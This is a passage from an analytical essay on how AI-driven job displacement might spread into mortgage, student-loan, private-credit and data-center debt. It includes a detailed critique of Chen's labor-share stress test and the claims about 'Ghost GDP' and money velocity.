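| All debt, including other types | $19.11 trillion | 2.91% | 2.57% |

Five percent of household debt was at least slightly late in the third quarter, up from 4.7 percent in the second. That is in line with pre-pandemic levels and far below those of the financial crisis, according to Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*. Borrowing on home equity credit lines grew by $23 billion, the most since 2005. In CitriniResearch's scenario, professionals draw on these credit lines as their pay falls. But homeowners with older, low-rate mortgages also use them to borrow without refinancing,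 so the increase alone is weak evidence of distress.

The housing analyst McBride (2026) reports in *Q3 NY Fed Report* that most recent mortgages went to borrowers with excellent credit (scores above 760), and almost none to people with scores below 620. The 25th-percentile credit score for new mortgages fell slightly in the third quarter, by six points. He also finds that no state stands out for late mortgage payments, whereas Nevada, California, Florida and Arizona did during the housing bust.

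Liberty Street Economics found that in the lowest-income quarter of zip codes, the share of mortgage debt becoming seriously delinquent rose from about 0.5 percent in 2021 to nearly 3 percent by late 2025. The highest-income quarter saw little change. This is the reverse of the pattern in CitriniResearch's scenario and closer to Apollo's finding that pay losses in AI-exposed occupations have so far fallen on low earners. However, higher living costs and the end of pandemic relief could explain the delinquency pattern without AI.

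Local job markets matter too. In areas where unemployment rose most over the year, the rate at which mortgages became delinquent increased by nearly 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points where unemployment was stable or falling. The increase was less closely linked to local house prices.

The Mortgage Bankers Association measures delinquency by the number of loans rather than dollars owed, and includes loans only one payment behind. On that measure, 4.42 percent of mortgages were late in the third quarter, up from 3.99 percent a year earlier, and 2.12 percent were seriously delinquent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Mortgage Delinquencies Reach 4.42% in Third Quarter, MBA Reports* (2026). The share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration that were in foreclosure rose to 1.89 percent, the highest since early 2017. Many of these loans go to buyers with small down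 payments.

Mortgage delinquency closely tracks the unemployment rate, according to Marina Walsh of the MBA (McBride 2026). Unemployment was only 4.1 percent in October. If displaced professionals take badly paid jobs instead of staying unemployed, delinquencies could rise while the unemployment rate stays normal.

### The safest borrowers on paper

Credit scores record whether people have repaid their debts, and lenders also check income and employment, but none of this measures whether AI can do the borrower's job. Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) report in *The Safe-Tail Paradox* that the borrowers that banks' scoring models rate safest are also the most exposed to losing labor income because of AI. Steady employment and high pay improve a borrower's rating, but they are also common in office jobs where AI can do many of the tasks.

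Banks hold the least capital against the loans they consider safest, so they have the least protection if they misjudge those loans. Hurlin and Pérignon built an artificial portfolio resembling the French mortgage market and simulated the effect of increasing AI adoption on its borrowers. Capital requirements rose six times as much in the safest class as in the riskiest. Because the borrowers are synthetic, the exercise is good evidence that bank models don't capture this risk, but not of losses that French banks have suffered or will suffer.

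There is less evidence on real borrowers. Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage-analytics firm RiskSpan, say that the most exposed occupations cluster in the metropolitan areas with the most large prime mortgages, but acknowledge that records of borrowers' occupations are too incomplete to support assumptions about AI job losses. Martin (2026) reports in *Mortgage belt suburbs most exposed to AI job risk* that the research firm FoundIt flagged hundreds of Australian suburbs where AI job cuts and stalled wages could coincide with high mortgage debt. A suburb's average can mislead, because the people with exposed jobs may not be the ones with large loans. Most Australian mortgages have variable rates, so a rate cut would lower payments quickly.

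A borrower's exposure to AI is also a poor guide to how well they would cope with losing their job. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026) finds that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million highly exposed American workers are in jobs whose holders generally have a high capacity to manage a change of work. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, lack that capacity, often because they have little saved, few local opportunities or narrow skills. They may fall behind on their debts sooner than software engineers would, but they probably each owe much less. If the engineers' advantage depends on finding another well-paid office job, it would shrink as AI took over more of those jobs.

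### Student loans and rent

Student debt could become a problem earlier than mortgages if firms stop hiring graduates. In mid-2026, 10.6 percent of student debt was at least 90 days late, according to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026), though new delinquencies had slowed from the year before, when missed payments began to reappear on credit reports after the pandemic pause. A graduate can't sell a degree to repay the loan, and bankruptcy rarely cancels the debt, but payments linked to income can fall with pay. The federal government holds most student loans, so taxpayers would bear most of the losses.

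Rent adjusts sooner than a mortgage payment because a typical lease lasts a year. Renters who lose their jobs can move somewhere cheaper or share a home when the lease ends, but many have little saved and could face eviction before then. If enough tenants leave an expensive city, rents there fall, which helps the tenants who stay but leaves landlords with less income to pay their own mortgages.

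## How would the damage reach company debt and its lenders?

A company that borrowed against its subscription revenue has much the same problem as a household that borrowed against a salary. The company may lose sales because its customers have lost their jobs, or because they use AI to pay it less. Customers can cut their payments this way while employment and total spending are still healthy, so company loans could go bad before mortgages do.

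### Fees that depend on inconvenience

Many service companies profit because it takes effort to compare prices, change suppliers or read the small print. Chen calls these obstacles frictions, and argues that AI agents will remove many of them by searching, comparing and negotiating for customers. He splits a middleman's margin, meaning what it earns on each transaction, into two parts:

*m* = *m*₀ + *γφ*.

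Here *m*₀ is what the company earns for the service itself, such as processing a booking. The level of friction is *φ*, and *γ* is how much the company earns from each unit of it. Friction shrinks as AI's capability, *A*, improves:

*φ* = *φ*₀ × exp(−*gA*),

where *φ*₀ is the friction before AI and *g* measures how effectively AI removes it. Each equal step in capability removes the same fraction of the friction that is left.

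Suppose a travel site keeps $10 of each booking, $7 of it because customers don't shop around. If AI agents remove half of that friction, the site's fee falls to $6.50. Removing half of the remaining friction lowers the fee to $4.75, and further advances bring it closer to $3.

Chen estimates how much of the margin depends on friction in seven American industries.

| Industry | Yearly revenue | Share of margin from friction | Switching costs | Regulatory barriers | Overall exposure |
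|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sold per user | $300 billion | 60–80% | Moderate | Low | High |
| Management consulting | $330 billion | 50–70% | Low | Low | High |
| Travel booking | $60 billion | 60–80% | Low | Low | High |
| Card payments | $120 billion | 40–60% | High | High | Moderate |
| Financial advice | $120 billion | 30–50% | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Legal services | $370 billion | 30–50% | Moderate | High | Low to moderate |
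| Insurance brokerage | $50 billion | 40–50% | Moderate | High | Low to moderate |

The three highly exposed industries take in about half of the total revenue. But the formula fits travel sites, which are middlemen, better than it fits software or consulting. A software company sells a tool that does some of the work, and AI threatens it mainly by doing that work itself or by replacing the employees who use the tool, in which case even *m*₀ could be lost.

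Chen predicts thinner margins but doesn't expect whole industries to disappear. He adds a minimum level of friction to the formula because some obstacles will remain. Lawyers and financial advisers need licenses, and customers want somebody to be accountable for a bad insurance or investment decision. Network effects, multi-year contracts and data that is hard to move also discourage customers from switching.

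His card payment example shows how much these limits can matter. Card fees on a $100 purchase are $2 to $3. About $1 of that funds the customer's rewards and $0.30 covers fraud protection, so a $2.50 fee leaves $1.20 to save. AI agents could pay with stablecoins, digital tokens whose value usually tracks the dollar, but converting money into and out of them costs $0.50 to $1.50, and the buyer or the shop bears any fraud losses, so the saving could easily be zero. Chen puts stablecoin payments at $390 billion in 2025, compared with more than $10 trillion a year on cards.

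Customers can spend the fees they save on other things, but the middleman still has to repay its debts.

### From a software contract to a bad loan

Private equity firms buy companies partly with borrowed money, which the purchased company must repay. They liked software companies because customers renewed their subscriptions every year. Debt in recent software buyouts averaged 5.6 times yearly earnings (before interest, taxes and depreciation), compared with 5.1 for buyouts in general, according to figures from the data provider PitchBook LCD cited by the website closelooknet. In the website's example deal, the buyer pays 20 times earnings and borrows 5.5 times earnings.

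Suppose a software company has revenue of $400 million and costs of $300 million, so it earns $100 million. On those terms, its price is $2 billion and its debt is $550 million. At 10 percent interest, it pays $55 million a year.

| Case | Revenue | Earnings | Company's value | Debt relative to value | Earnings relative to interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | $400m | $100m | $2,000m | 28% | 1.8 |
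| Buyers now pay only 10 times earnings | $400m | $100m | $1,000m | 55% | 1.8 |
| The same, and revenue falls 10% | $360m | $60m | $600m | 92% | 1.1 |
| The same, and revenue falls 15% | $340m | $40m | $400m | 138% | 0.7 |

The lender depends on the company's subscriptions both to pay the interest and to support the company's value. At purchase, the loan looks very safe because the company could lose 72 percent of its value and still be worth as much as its debt. But with costs unchanged, a 10 percent drop in revenue cuts earnings by 40 percent. If every customer got the 30 percent discount in CitriniResearch's story, the company would make a loss.

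Fund managers told AsianInvestor that they protect themselves with low loan-to-value ratios, their own data and direct measures of cash flow (Shperlik, 2026, *Private debt managers filter AI risk in software lending*). In this example, cash flow is the better guide because the loan-to-value ratio looks safest just before the value collapses. Lenders sized some software loans by subscription revenue because the borrowers had little profit to measure.

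Most private credit loans have floating rates, unlike the usual American mortgage, so a central bank could help these borrowers quickly by cutting rates. A cut of 3 percentage points would lower the company's interest to $38.5 million, which it could pay even after losing 15 percent of its revenue. The Federal Reserve instead raised rates in September, which increases these borrowers' interest payments.

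### Funds and life insurers

Private credit funds managed more than $2.5 trillion worldwide by 2024, according to figures Chen cites. These funds often borrow, which enlarges their investors' losses. The investors lose money before the funds' lenders do.

A fund with $100 million in loans, half of it financed with borrowed money, might have lent $20 million to software companies. If a quarter of those software loans default and the fund recovers half of what they owe, it loses $2.5 million, or 5 percent of its investors' money. If all of them default at the same recovery rate, investors lose 20 percent, but the banks that lent to the fund are still repaid in full. Software losses alone would therefore hurt investors long before they threatened banks.

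Life insurers are among those investors. They owe money to policyholders over decades, so they can hold loans that pay more interest but are hard to sell. Some belong to the same groups as the funds. Apollo owns Athene, for example, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. An insurer has much less room for losses than a fund's other investors, because it has promised its policyholders fixed amounts. If its capital equals 10 percent of its assets, a 3 percent loss on those assets uses up 30 percent of its capital.

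According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), British life insurers' direct exposure was still modest in mid-2026, but some planned to increase it. American private capital firms had also recently bought two large British insurers. British insurers were making more use of funded reinsurance, in which an insurer pays another company to take on its policies and invest the money. If that company fails, the policies return to the original insurer, possibly with a portfolio of bad loans.

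Chen acknowledges that private credit had heavy debts, weak loan conditions and unclear valuations before AI became a threat. AI adds a reason for many loans to fail together. It could undercut companies that make software for dentists, law firms and payroll departments at the same time, so a lender with loans to all three might have spread its risk less than it thought.

### Why private prices lag

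Software shares fell within hours of bad news in February 2026. A fund that had lent to similar companies might not have reported a loss until June, because private credit funds typically report the value of their assets 60 to 90 days late. These loans rarely trade, so managers estimate their value with models. Chen says that in past periods of stress, public bond prices moved months before private valuations did. The gap between the two is a useful warning sign, but it also means that insurers that invest in the funds have to put in more money later than they otherwise would.

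Slow valuations have some benefits. Share prices can overreact, and a fund that doesn't have to sell can wait while its borrowers keep paying interest. But investors who leave before the fund admits a loss pass their part of it on to those who stay. If a fund reports that a share is worth $100 when it is really worth $90, and holders of 5 percent of the shares cash out at $100, the remaining shares are then worth about $89.50 each.

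Many private credit funds don't allow early withdrawals. Funds open to wealthy individuals usually limit withdrawals to 5 percent of the fund each quarter, so about 19 percent of the money could leave in a year. The Bank of England notes that such limits can encourage investors to ask for their money early because they fear being unable to get it later.

### Software lending in 2026

By late March 2026, fear of AI had spread from software shares to the funds that lend to software companies. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) links the sell-offs in software shares to news about AI, and it links growing doubts about private credit to loans to software companies. Investors asked to withdraw unusually large amounts from several international funds, and some funds limited withdrawals while others paid. The effect on British financial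 stability was small.

Shares in companies that manage such funds also fell. Ares had lost 34 percent of its value during the year and Apollo about a fifth, according to City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test* (2026). Morgan Stanley predicted that AI could push default rates in private lending as high as 8 percent. At that default rate, the fund in the example above would lose 8 percent of its investors' money if it recovered half of each bad loan.

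Actual defaults rose much less. *私募信贷风险暗涌*, a Chinese article by 龙, reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis in August found the highest rates of bad loans in at least five years at funds run by Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub. The rate at Blue Owl's fund was 2.8 percent. But most of the troubled borrowers, such as a dental services company and a maker of plastic film, were in healthcare or in industries hurt by oil prices. Software companies made up over 20 percent of many portfolios, and analysts feared that defaults would spread to them. Blue Owl's co-chief executive said its watch list of struggling borrowers had not changed materially in a year, while Ares, Golub and KKR reported longer lists.

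The most prominent failures also had other causes. Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender that defaulted in February, had heavy debts and faced allegations of fraud. Its failure is good evidence that private lenders can overlook serious problems, but not that AI caused any of those problems.

Default rates may understate the trouble, because lenders can postpone a default. The Bank of England found that struggling borrowers were extending their loans or adding unpaid interest to the debt. If the software company above added all its interest to the debt for three years at 10 percent, it would owe $732 million instead of $550 million. It would then need its revenue to grow, which AI makes less likely.

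New loans have also become harder to get. Vukelj (2026) reports in *Private Credit* that direct lending to software companies owned by private equity was declining by October, with a few exceptions. This could cause defaults even among companies that keep their customers, because few can fully repay a buyout loan when it comes due without taking out another.

### Borrowing for data centers

Loans for data centers have the opposite weakness, because they go bad if AI earns less than its backers expect.

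The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies doing the spending, mostly as debt. The Bank of England also cites an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit financing rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025.

In its November 26 *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one market had become more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the committee expected the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about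 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data center operators included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government.

The Bank put the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at over $4 trillion. According to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), that total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. It therefore measures what the companies have promised to pay, not what lenders expect to lose. Many of these promises don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts. For instance, a separate entity may borrow to build a data center, while a hyperscaler leases the building and guarantees part of the loan.

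Circular financing can make demand for AI look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales before any customer has paid for the AI. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a buyer.

Long loans are another risk. Most of the debt so far has paid for buildings and runs for more than ten years, but a building that can't support the newest chips may lose its tenants before the debt is repaid. Chips wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, and JP Morgan estimates that they may require more than $2 trillion in funding over five years.

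Investors already demand high yields from some borrowers because of these risks. Faisal reports that the data center company CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18 percent. The hyperscalers are financially far stronger. In July, most had high credit ratings and low debt ratios, and the Bank found that investors were readily buying their bonds.

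### Would a bust speed up automation?

Office jobs could become less safe if AI profits disappointed and data center construction collapsed. Rosalsky (2026) raises this possibility in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*, based on research into past recessions.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu (2020) found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that nearly all the decline in American routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, happened during downturns. A firm loses output while it reorganizes, and the lost output reduces its revenue less when sales are already weak. It may also use a recession to make layoffs it had put off, and not refill those jobs when sales recover.

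Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) tested this more directly in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* by comparing online job advertisements across American cities after the 2007–2009 recession. Employers in harder-hit cities raised their education and skill requirements more, and kept them higher through at least 2015. These increases accompanied more capital investment, which suggests that firms had changed how they worked and were not just taking advantage of a large supply of applicants.

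Evidence from other countries gives less support to the idea that recessions speed up automation. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) studied 71 recessions in 17 countries. Employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. The effect may occur mostly where firms can easily lay people off, as in the United States.

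An AI bust would also differ from those recessions because it would hit the suppliers of the technology. AI models and finished data centers would still exist, and owners with idle computers would have reason to rent them out cheaply, as the price of internet capacity fell after the telecom crash of 2001. But suppliers that had been selling below cost might raise prices or close, and employers with less credit might spend less on installing AI. Automation would be more likely to speed up if AI worked well but earned too little to repay its builders. If investors lost money because AI couldn't do the work, employers would have little reason to buy it.

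Both problems together would reduce demand more than either would alone. In the small economy at the start, income fell from 100 to 80 when the labor share dropped to 50 percent and, separately, when investment fell to 22.4. If both happened, income would be 22.4 / 0.35 = 64.

### Would the same lenders lose either way?

Private credit funds and life insurers can hold the debt of both software companies and data centers. Spreading money across the two limits the damage, but neither group of loans produces a gain to cover losses on the other, because a lender earns no more than the agreed interest when a borrower does well. Suppose a fund has $20 million in each kind of loan. If AI succeeds and the software loans lose a quarter of their value, the fund loses $5 million, while the data centers only repay what they owe. If AI disappoints, the data center loans lose value instead, and the software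 companies only repay what they owe.

Shareholders have a better hedge. Someone who owns shares in both software companies and AI suppliers can gain more from the suppliers than they lose on software.

A bust would also hurt software companies through the credit market. In July, the Bank of England examined a scenario in which American share prices fall 45 percent over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe debt. About half of the loss of British output came from those higher borrowing costs. The software company above would pay about $19 million more in interest each year if it refinanced at a rate 3.5 points higher, even if it had lost no customers to AI.

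The next table compares three outcomes for AI. It includes mortgages because many insurers and banks hold them too.

| Debt | AI works and its suppliers profit | AI disappoints | AI works but becomes very cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to software companies that AI undercuts | Losses | Losses mainly from recession and costlier credit | Losses |
| Data center loans | Mostly repaid | Losses | Losses |
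| Mortgages of displaced professionals | Losses | Losses mainly from recession | Losses |

The case in the last column is the worst for lenders. If competition drives the price of AI close to the cost of running it, companies can replace software and employees cheaply, but data centers may not earn enough to repay their loans. The Bank of England mentioned in November, while discussing cybersecurity, that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could cost less to run than proprietary ones. Lower prices would support demand, but an insurer with software loans, data center debt and mortgages could lose money on all three.

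## What did one formal stress test find, and does it hold up?

Lenders' losses would depend on how far and how fast workers' income falls. Chen's formulas for consumption, mortgage defaults and middlemen's fees take that fall as given. To estimate it, he wrote an equation for the labor share and simulated ten years of AI progress at three speeds. In the fastest case, American consumption falls by 15 to 30 percent.

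Chen, who works in New York University's department of electrical and computer engineering, dated the paper March 11, 2026. In November, a different paper replaced it under the same entry on the preprint server arXiv. The stress test is in the March version. The replacement examines what employment data can show about AI's effect on jobs, so an older citation may now lead to a paper on a different subject.

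### The labor-share equation

In the model, the labor share changes each year by

*ρ* − *d* × *f* − *β* × *π*.

The first term, *ρ*, is reinstatement, the new work that AI creates for people. It grows as AI improves, but less than proportionally, because training and regulation take time. The second term is direct displacement, where *f* increases with the growth rate of AI's capability and *d* is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated. The last term is the feedback from weak demand. If firms expected to sell 100 and sold 95, *π* is 0.05, and *β* measures how strongly they respond by automating more.

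Suppose AI's capability grows 20 percent a year and *d* is 0.80. With Chen's numbers, AI takes 2.4 percentage points off the labor share each year, and new tasks add back about 0.5. If sales also come in 5 percent below expectations, the feedback takes off another 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 points. (These figures treat *f* as a straight line with his slope of 0.15. That fits his statement that new tasks roughly balance displacement when AI grows 5 percent a year.)

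Chen expects displacement to show up first as a hiring freeze, which is the hardest form to notice because nobody files for unemployment benefits when a vacancy disappears.

He distinguishes three regimes. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labor share holds steady or rises. If AI is faster but its growth rate stays below a threshold, the labor share falls to a lower level and stays there. Above the threshold, in the regime he calls "explosive", layoffs weaken demand, weak demand leads to more automation, and the labor share reaches zero in finite time unless the government steps in.

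A labor share of zero is hard to reconcile with another of his assumptions, that AI will only ever be able to do 40 to 80 percent of tasks. If the figure is 60 percent, the midpoint, and firms automate four-fifths of those tasks, people would still do 52 percent of all tasks. The labor share could reach zero only if that work became worthless.

### Three speeds of AI progress

Chen took several of the main settings below from other researchers' work, but he chose *β* himself to match how quickly the labor share fell in past episodes of rapid automation.

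| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting labor share | 56% |
| Workers' spending per extra dollar | 85 cents |
| Owners' spending per extra dollar | 15 cents |
| Highest fraction of automatable tasks that firms automate | 80% |
| Speed of adoption | 2.0 |
| Slope of displacement, *f*′ | 0.15 |
| Response to disappointing sales, *β* | 0.30 |
| New tasks at the start, *ρ* | 0.005 a year |

Chen assumes much faster adoption than the speed setting of 2.0 might suggest. Adoption follows an S-curve, and at that setting firms go from automating about 10 percent of the tasks AI can do to about 70 percent in two years. Chen uses the same speed in all three scenarios, including the mild one. Hospitals, courts and insurers would have to reorganize faster than they have for any earlier technology.

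The next table gives his consumption results. The labor shares in the last column come from a separate calculation that uses his settings but omits the feedback and holds adoption at its 80 percent ceiling from the start.

| Scenario | AI growth per year | Fall in consumption over ten years | Labor share after ten years, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | Gradual fall in the labor share; no range given | 55% |
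| Rapid | 20% | 5–12% | 39% |
| Extreme | 40% | 15–30% | 20% |

Chen says the labor share falls by 20 to 40 percent in the rapid scenario. Without any spiral, it would drop from 56 to 39 percent of income, a fall of 30 percent, which is the middle of that range. He attributes the crisis to three amplifiers that must all operate together: the feedback, fast adoption and the concentration of spending among high earners. But most of the fall in the labor share follows directly from the assumed rates of displacement and adoption.

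He compares the rapid scenario with the 2007–2009 recession, when consumption fell 5 percent in about a year and a half. The fall in his scenario is spread over a decade, so it would feel less like a crash but do more lasting damage. If consumption would otherwise have grown 2 percent a year, a fall of 5 to 12 percent over the decade would leave it 22 to 28 percent below that trend.

Chen repeatedly describes the exercise as a stress test, not a forecast, and lists the self-reinforcing feedback among the claims he considers speculative. He considers displacement better supported because pay grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023. But most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so other causes probably explain most of the difference.

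### The threshold for an explosion

To find out whether the spiral can run away, Chen asks what happens after a small disturbance to the labor share. The answer depends on a number called the eigenvalue. If it is negative, the disturbance fades, and if it is positive, the disturbance grows. He gives it as

*λ* = −(*d* × *f*′ − *ρ*′ + *β* × *c*),

where *ρ*′ is how quickly new tasks respond to better AI and *c* is workers' 85 cents. With his settings, that is

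−(0.12 − 0.0015 + 0.255) = −0.37.

A disturbance would shrink by half in less than two years. Because *f*′ is constant in the calibration, faster AI progress would not change this through displacement, so the economy is stable in the extreme scenario too.

In the sentence after the formula, Chen says the economy is stable when displacement is not too large compared with new tasks and feedback. The formula implies the reverse, since stronger displacement makes the eigenvalue more negative. The mistake seems to begin with *f*′, which measures how displacement responds to AI's growth rate. A calculation about disturbances to the labor share requires a measure of how displacement responds to the labor share.

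Chen then gives a formula for the threshold, which he says comes from setting the eigenvalue to zero:

threshold = [(1 − *βc*) / (*βc*)] × *f*′ × [1 + *ρ* / (*d* × *f*′)].

The threshold formula doesn't follow from the eigenvalue, but it can still be checked against his scenarios. With *β* × *c* at 0.255, the threshold is 0.44 without new tasks and 0.46 with them. He describes the extreme scenario as explosive, but its growth rate is 0.40, so it is stable by his own formula. A slightly larger *β* of 0.34 would lower the threshold to 0.38 and make the extreme scenario explosive, but the rapid scenario would become explosive only if *β* were above 0.5.

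The threshold is also sensitive to other choices. The 70-cent gap between workers' and owners' spending is what matters for demand, so the formula should arguably use 0.70 instead of 0.85.

| Version of the threshold formula, with new tasks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.46 |
| With the 70-cent gap between workers and owners | 0.59 |
| With a 50-cent gap (owners spend 35 cents) | 0.89 |
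| As published, but AI displaces workers twice as readily | 0.89 |

The last row can't be right, because if AI replaced people twice as easily, a runaway spiral should be easier to start, yet the formula implies it would be much harder.

The model also doesn't specify a unit for AI capability, and without one, nobody can tell which side of the threshold the economy is on. Chen says his growth rates span those documented by METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI can complete. In 2025, METR found that this length had been doubling about every seven months, which in the model's terms is a growth rate of about 1.2, far above any of the thresholds in the table. Someone who measured AI by its scores on a test with a maximum of 100 could get a rate close to zero.

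### Firms that never learn

The feedback depends on sales falling short of what firms expected. A firm that expected to sell 100 and sold 95 automates more, but if it expects 95 the next year and sells 95, *π* is zero and the feedback stops. For weak demand to keep taking 1.5 points a year off the labor share, sales would have to come in 5 percent below expectations every year, even after firms had seen several such shortfalls.

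A small fix gives a more sensible threshold. Suppose that firms correct part of their error each year, that output and other spending stay constant, and that each one-point fall in the labor share lowers demand by 0.70 points. The spiral then explodes only if firms correct less than about a fifth of their error each year. If each loss of sales also lowers incomes and causes further losses, as in the small economy at the start, the threshold rises to a little over a third. AI's growth rate determines how fast the labor share falls but doesn't appear in either threshold, so whether the spiral explodes depends entirely on how quickly firms correct their error.

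If firms correct their errors at a more realistic pace, say 63 percent within a year, the feedback in the first version makes the labor share fall about 27 percent faster than displacement alone would, which is worrying but not explosive.

Research on past recessions gives the feedback some support, since American employers seem to have automated more after 2008. But they were responding to one large surprise, and Chen's spiral requires an endless series of them. A slump doesn't require repeated surprises, since output falls in Fornaro and Wolf's model even though firms foresee the weak sales.

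### Who buys the rest of the output?

Total spending in the model is consumption plus investment plus government purchases, but Chen gives an equation only for consumption. At the starting labor share, people consume

0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44 = 0.542,

or 54 percent of output. The actual figure, which also appears in his calibration, is 68 percent.

The effect on output depends on the missing equation. If output starts at 100, other spending must be 45.8. If the labor share then falls to 46 percent, consumption drops to 47.2 percent of output. Output settles at 45.8 / 0.528, or about 87, if other spending doesn't change, but stays at 100 if investment rises by 7. The model provides no basis for expecting either outcome.

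Chen's consumption formula also forces workers' and owners' spending rates to add up to 100 percent. If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, owners must spend 10. This restriction has no economic basis, but Chen defends it as cautious because it makes the slump worse. It hardly matters when other spending is fixed. If owners spend 35 cents of each extra dollar instead of 15, output falls by 12 percent instead of 13.

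His results are hard to reconcile because his model has no investment equation. The consumption formula implies that a 20 to 40 percent fall in the labor share would lower consumption's share of output by about 14 to 29 percent. Yet consumption falls only 5 to 12 percent in the rapid scenario. Both ranges can hold only if output grows by roughly 11 to 24 percent over the decade, and then somebody must be buying that output. Demand could still fall short if capacity grew faster than output, but the size of the shortfall would depend on investment.

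### One draw in seven

Chen also ran the simulation 2,000 times, drawing all the settings at random each time. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers and there was no crisis. In about 14 percent of the runs (280), demand fell short by more than 30 percent. He calls this comparable to the chance of a major financial crisis in any given decade.

The 14 percent is the share of combinations of settings that produced a crisis. It depends on the ranges from which he drew them, so it is not a probability in that sense. Suppose a crisis happens whenever AI's growth rate exceeds 0.35. If the draws are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.40, a crisis occurs in 14 percent of them. If someone extends the range to 0.60, the share rises to 45 percent, even though nothing about the world has changed.

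The threshold for a crisis is also extremely high. American consumption fell 17 percent in the lockdowns of early 2020, the largest quarterly drop in Chen's comparison of postwar recessions. A shortfall of 10 percent would ruin many borrowers, but the test would count it as benign. The draws are more useful for identifying which settings matter, and Chen reports that AI's growth rate and the creation of new tasks matter most.

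### Ghost GDP

The phrase "Ghost GDP" was in circulation before Chen used it. CitriniResearch put it in the February memo, and Brady (2026) discussed it in a newsletter for chief executives two days later. Chen doesn't cite the memo, and he gives the phrase a precise meaning:

Ghost GDP = growth of output − growth of total labor income.

If output grows 5 percent and total pay grows 3 percent, Ghost GDP is 2 percentage points. This definition avoids the accounting mistake in the memo's version. But since the labor share is pay divided by output, Ghost GDP is just the rate at which the labor share falls. In this example, the labor share drops from 56 to about 54.9 percent, while workers as a group earn 3 percent more.

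The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a slump from a boom. In Fornaro and Wolf's calibration, the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent whether or not the central bank keeps everyone employed. Ghost GDP comes to about 5 points in both cases, although output shrinks in one and grows in the other.

Chen warns that GDP, productivity and company earnings may look healthy while consumers are in trouble. That could happen, but only if other spending replaces the lost consumption. Suppose GDP is 100, consumption makes up 68 of it, and consumption falls by 12 percent. To keep GDP at 100, the combined total of investment, government purchases and net exports would have to rise by about a quarter, from 32 to 40. Many families and their lenders might then be in distress even though total spending had not fallen.

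### Does money change hands more slowly?

CitriniResearch wrote that in its scenario "the velocity of money flatlined". Velocity is how many times a year the average dollar pays for newly produced goods and services. The St. Louis Fed's *Velocity of M2 Money Stock (M2V)* calculates it as GDP at current prices divided by M2, a measure of money that includes cash, bank deposits and retail money market funds. In the first quarter of 2026, velocity was 1.41.

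In Chen's formula, velocity moves in proportion to the share of income that people consume, unless government transfers make up the difference. The table shows the result for the 10-point fall in the labor share in the CitriniResearch scenario.

| Spending per extra dollar | Consumed at a 56% labor share | Consumed at a 46% labor share | Change in velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers 85 cents, owners 15 | 54.2% | 47.2% | −13% |
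| Workers 85 cents, owners 35 | 63.0% | 58.0% | −8% |

Velocity would drop from 1.41 to about 1.23 in the first case and 1.30 in the second. But GDP includes investment, so a dollar spent on a data center counts toward velocity as much as a dollar spent on dinner. If investment replaced the lost consumption, velocity would not change. If the amount of money stayed the same, a 13 percent fall in velocity would mean a 13 percent fall in GDP. Velocity can fall while GDP grows only if the amount of money grows faster than GDP.

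That is largely what happened in the past. Chen counts a 36 percent fall in velocity since 1997 among the conditions that prepare the way for a slump. The fall means that Americans now hold about 71 cents of M2 for each dollar of yearly GDP, up from about 45 cents in 1997. Financer's *Velocity of M2 Money Stock Explained* attributes the fall partly to the Federal Reserve, which greatly increased the amount of money in response to the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. Low interest rates also contributed. In *What Does Money Velocity Tell Us about Low Inflation in the U.S.?*, Wen attributed a drop in the velocity of cash and bank reserves, a narrower kind of money, to short-term interest rates close to zero. When safe bonds pay almost nothing, people give up little by holding money instead.

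The falling labor share could account for only part of the drop in velocity since 1997, even by Chen's formula. He reports a long-run fall in the labor share of 19 percent. If all of that had happened since 1997, the formula would give a drop in velocity of about 14 percent, or 9 percent if owners spend 35 cents of each dollar.

Consumption's share of GDP is a more direct test, because the formula works entirely through it. That share was about 65 percent in 1997 and is 68 percent in Chen's calibration. It rose while velocity fell by more than a third, so a shift of income away from people who consume can't explain the fall in velocity. Households may have kept consuming by borrowing, as Mian, Straub and Sufi found for the years before 2008, and governments supported them with transfers. Velocity is therefore a poor way to track the labor share, although households' reliance on borrowing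 and transfers is a good reason to worry about it.

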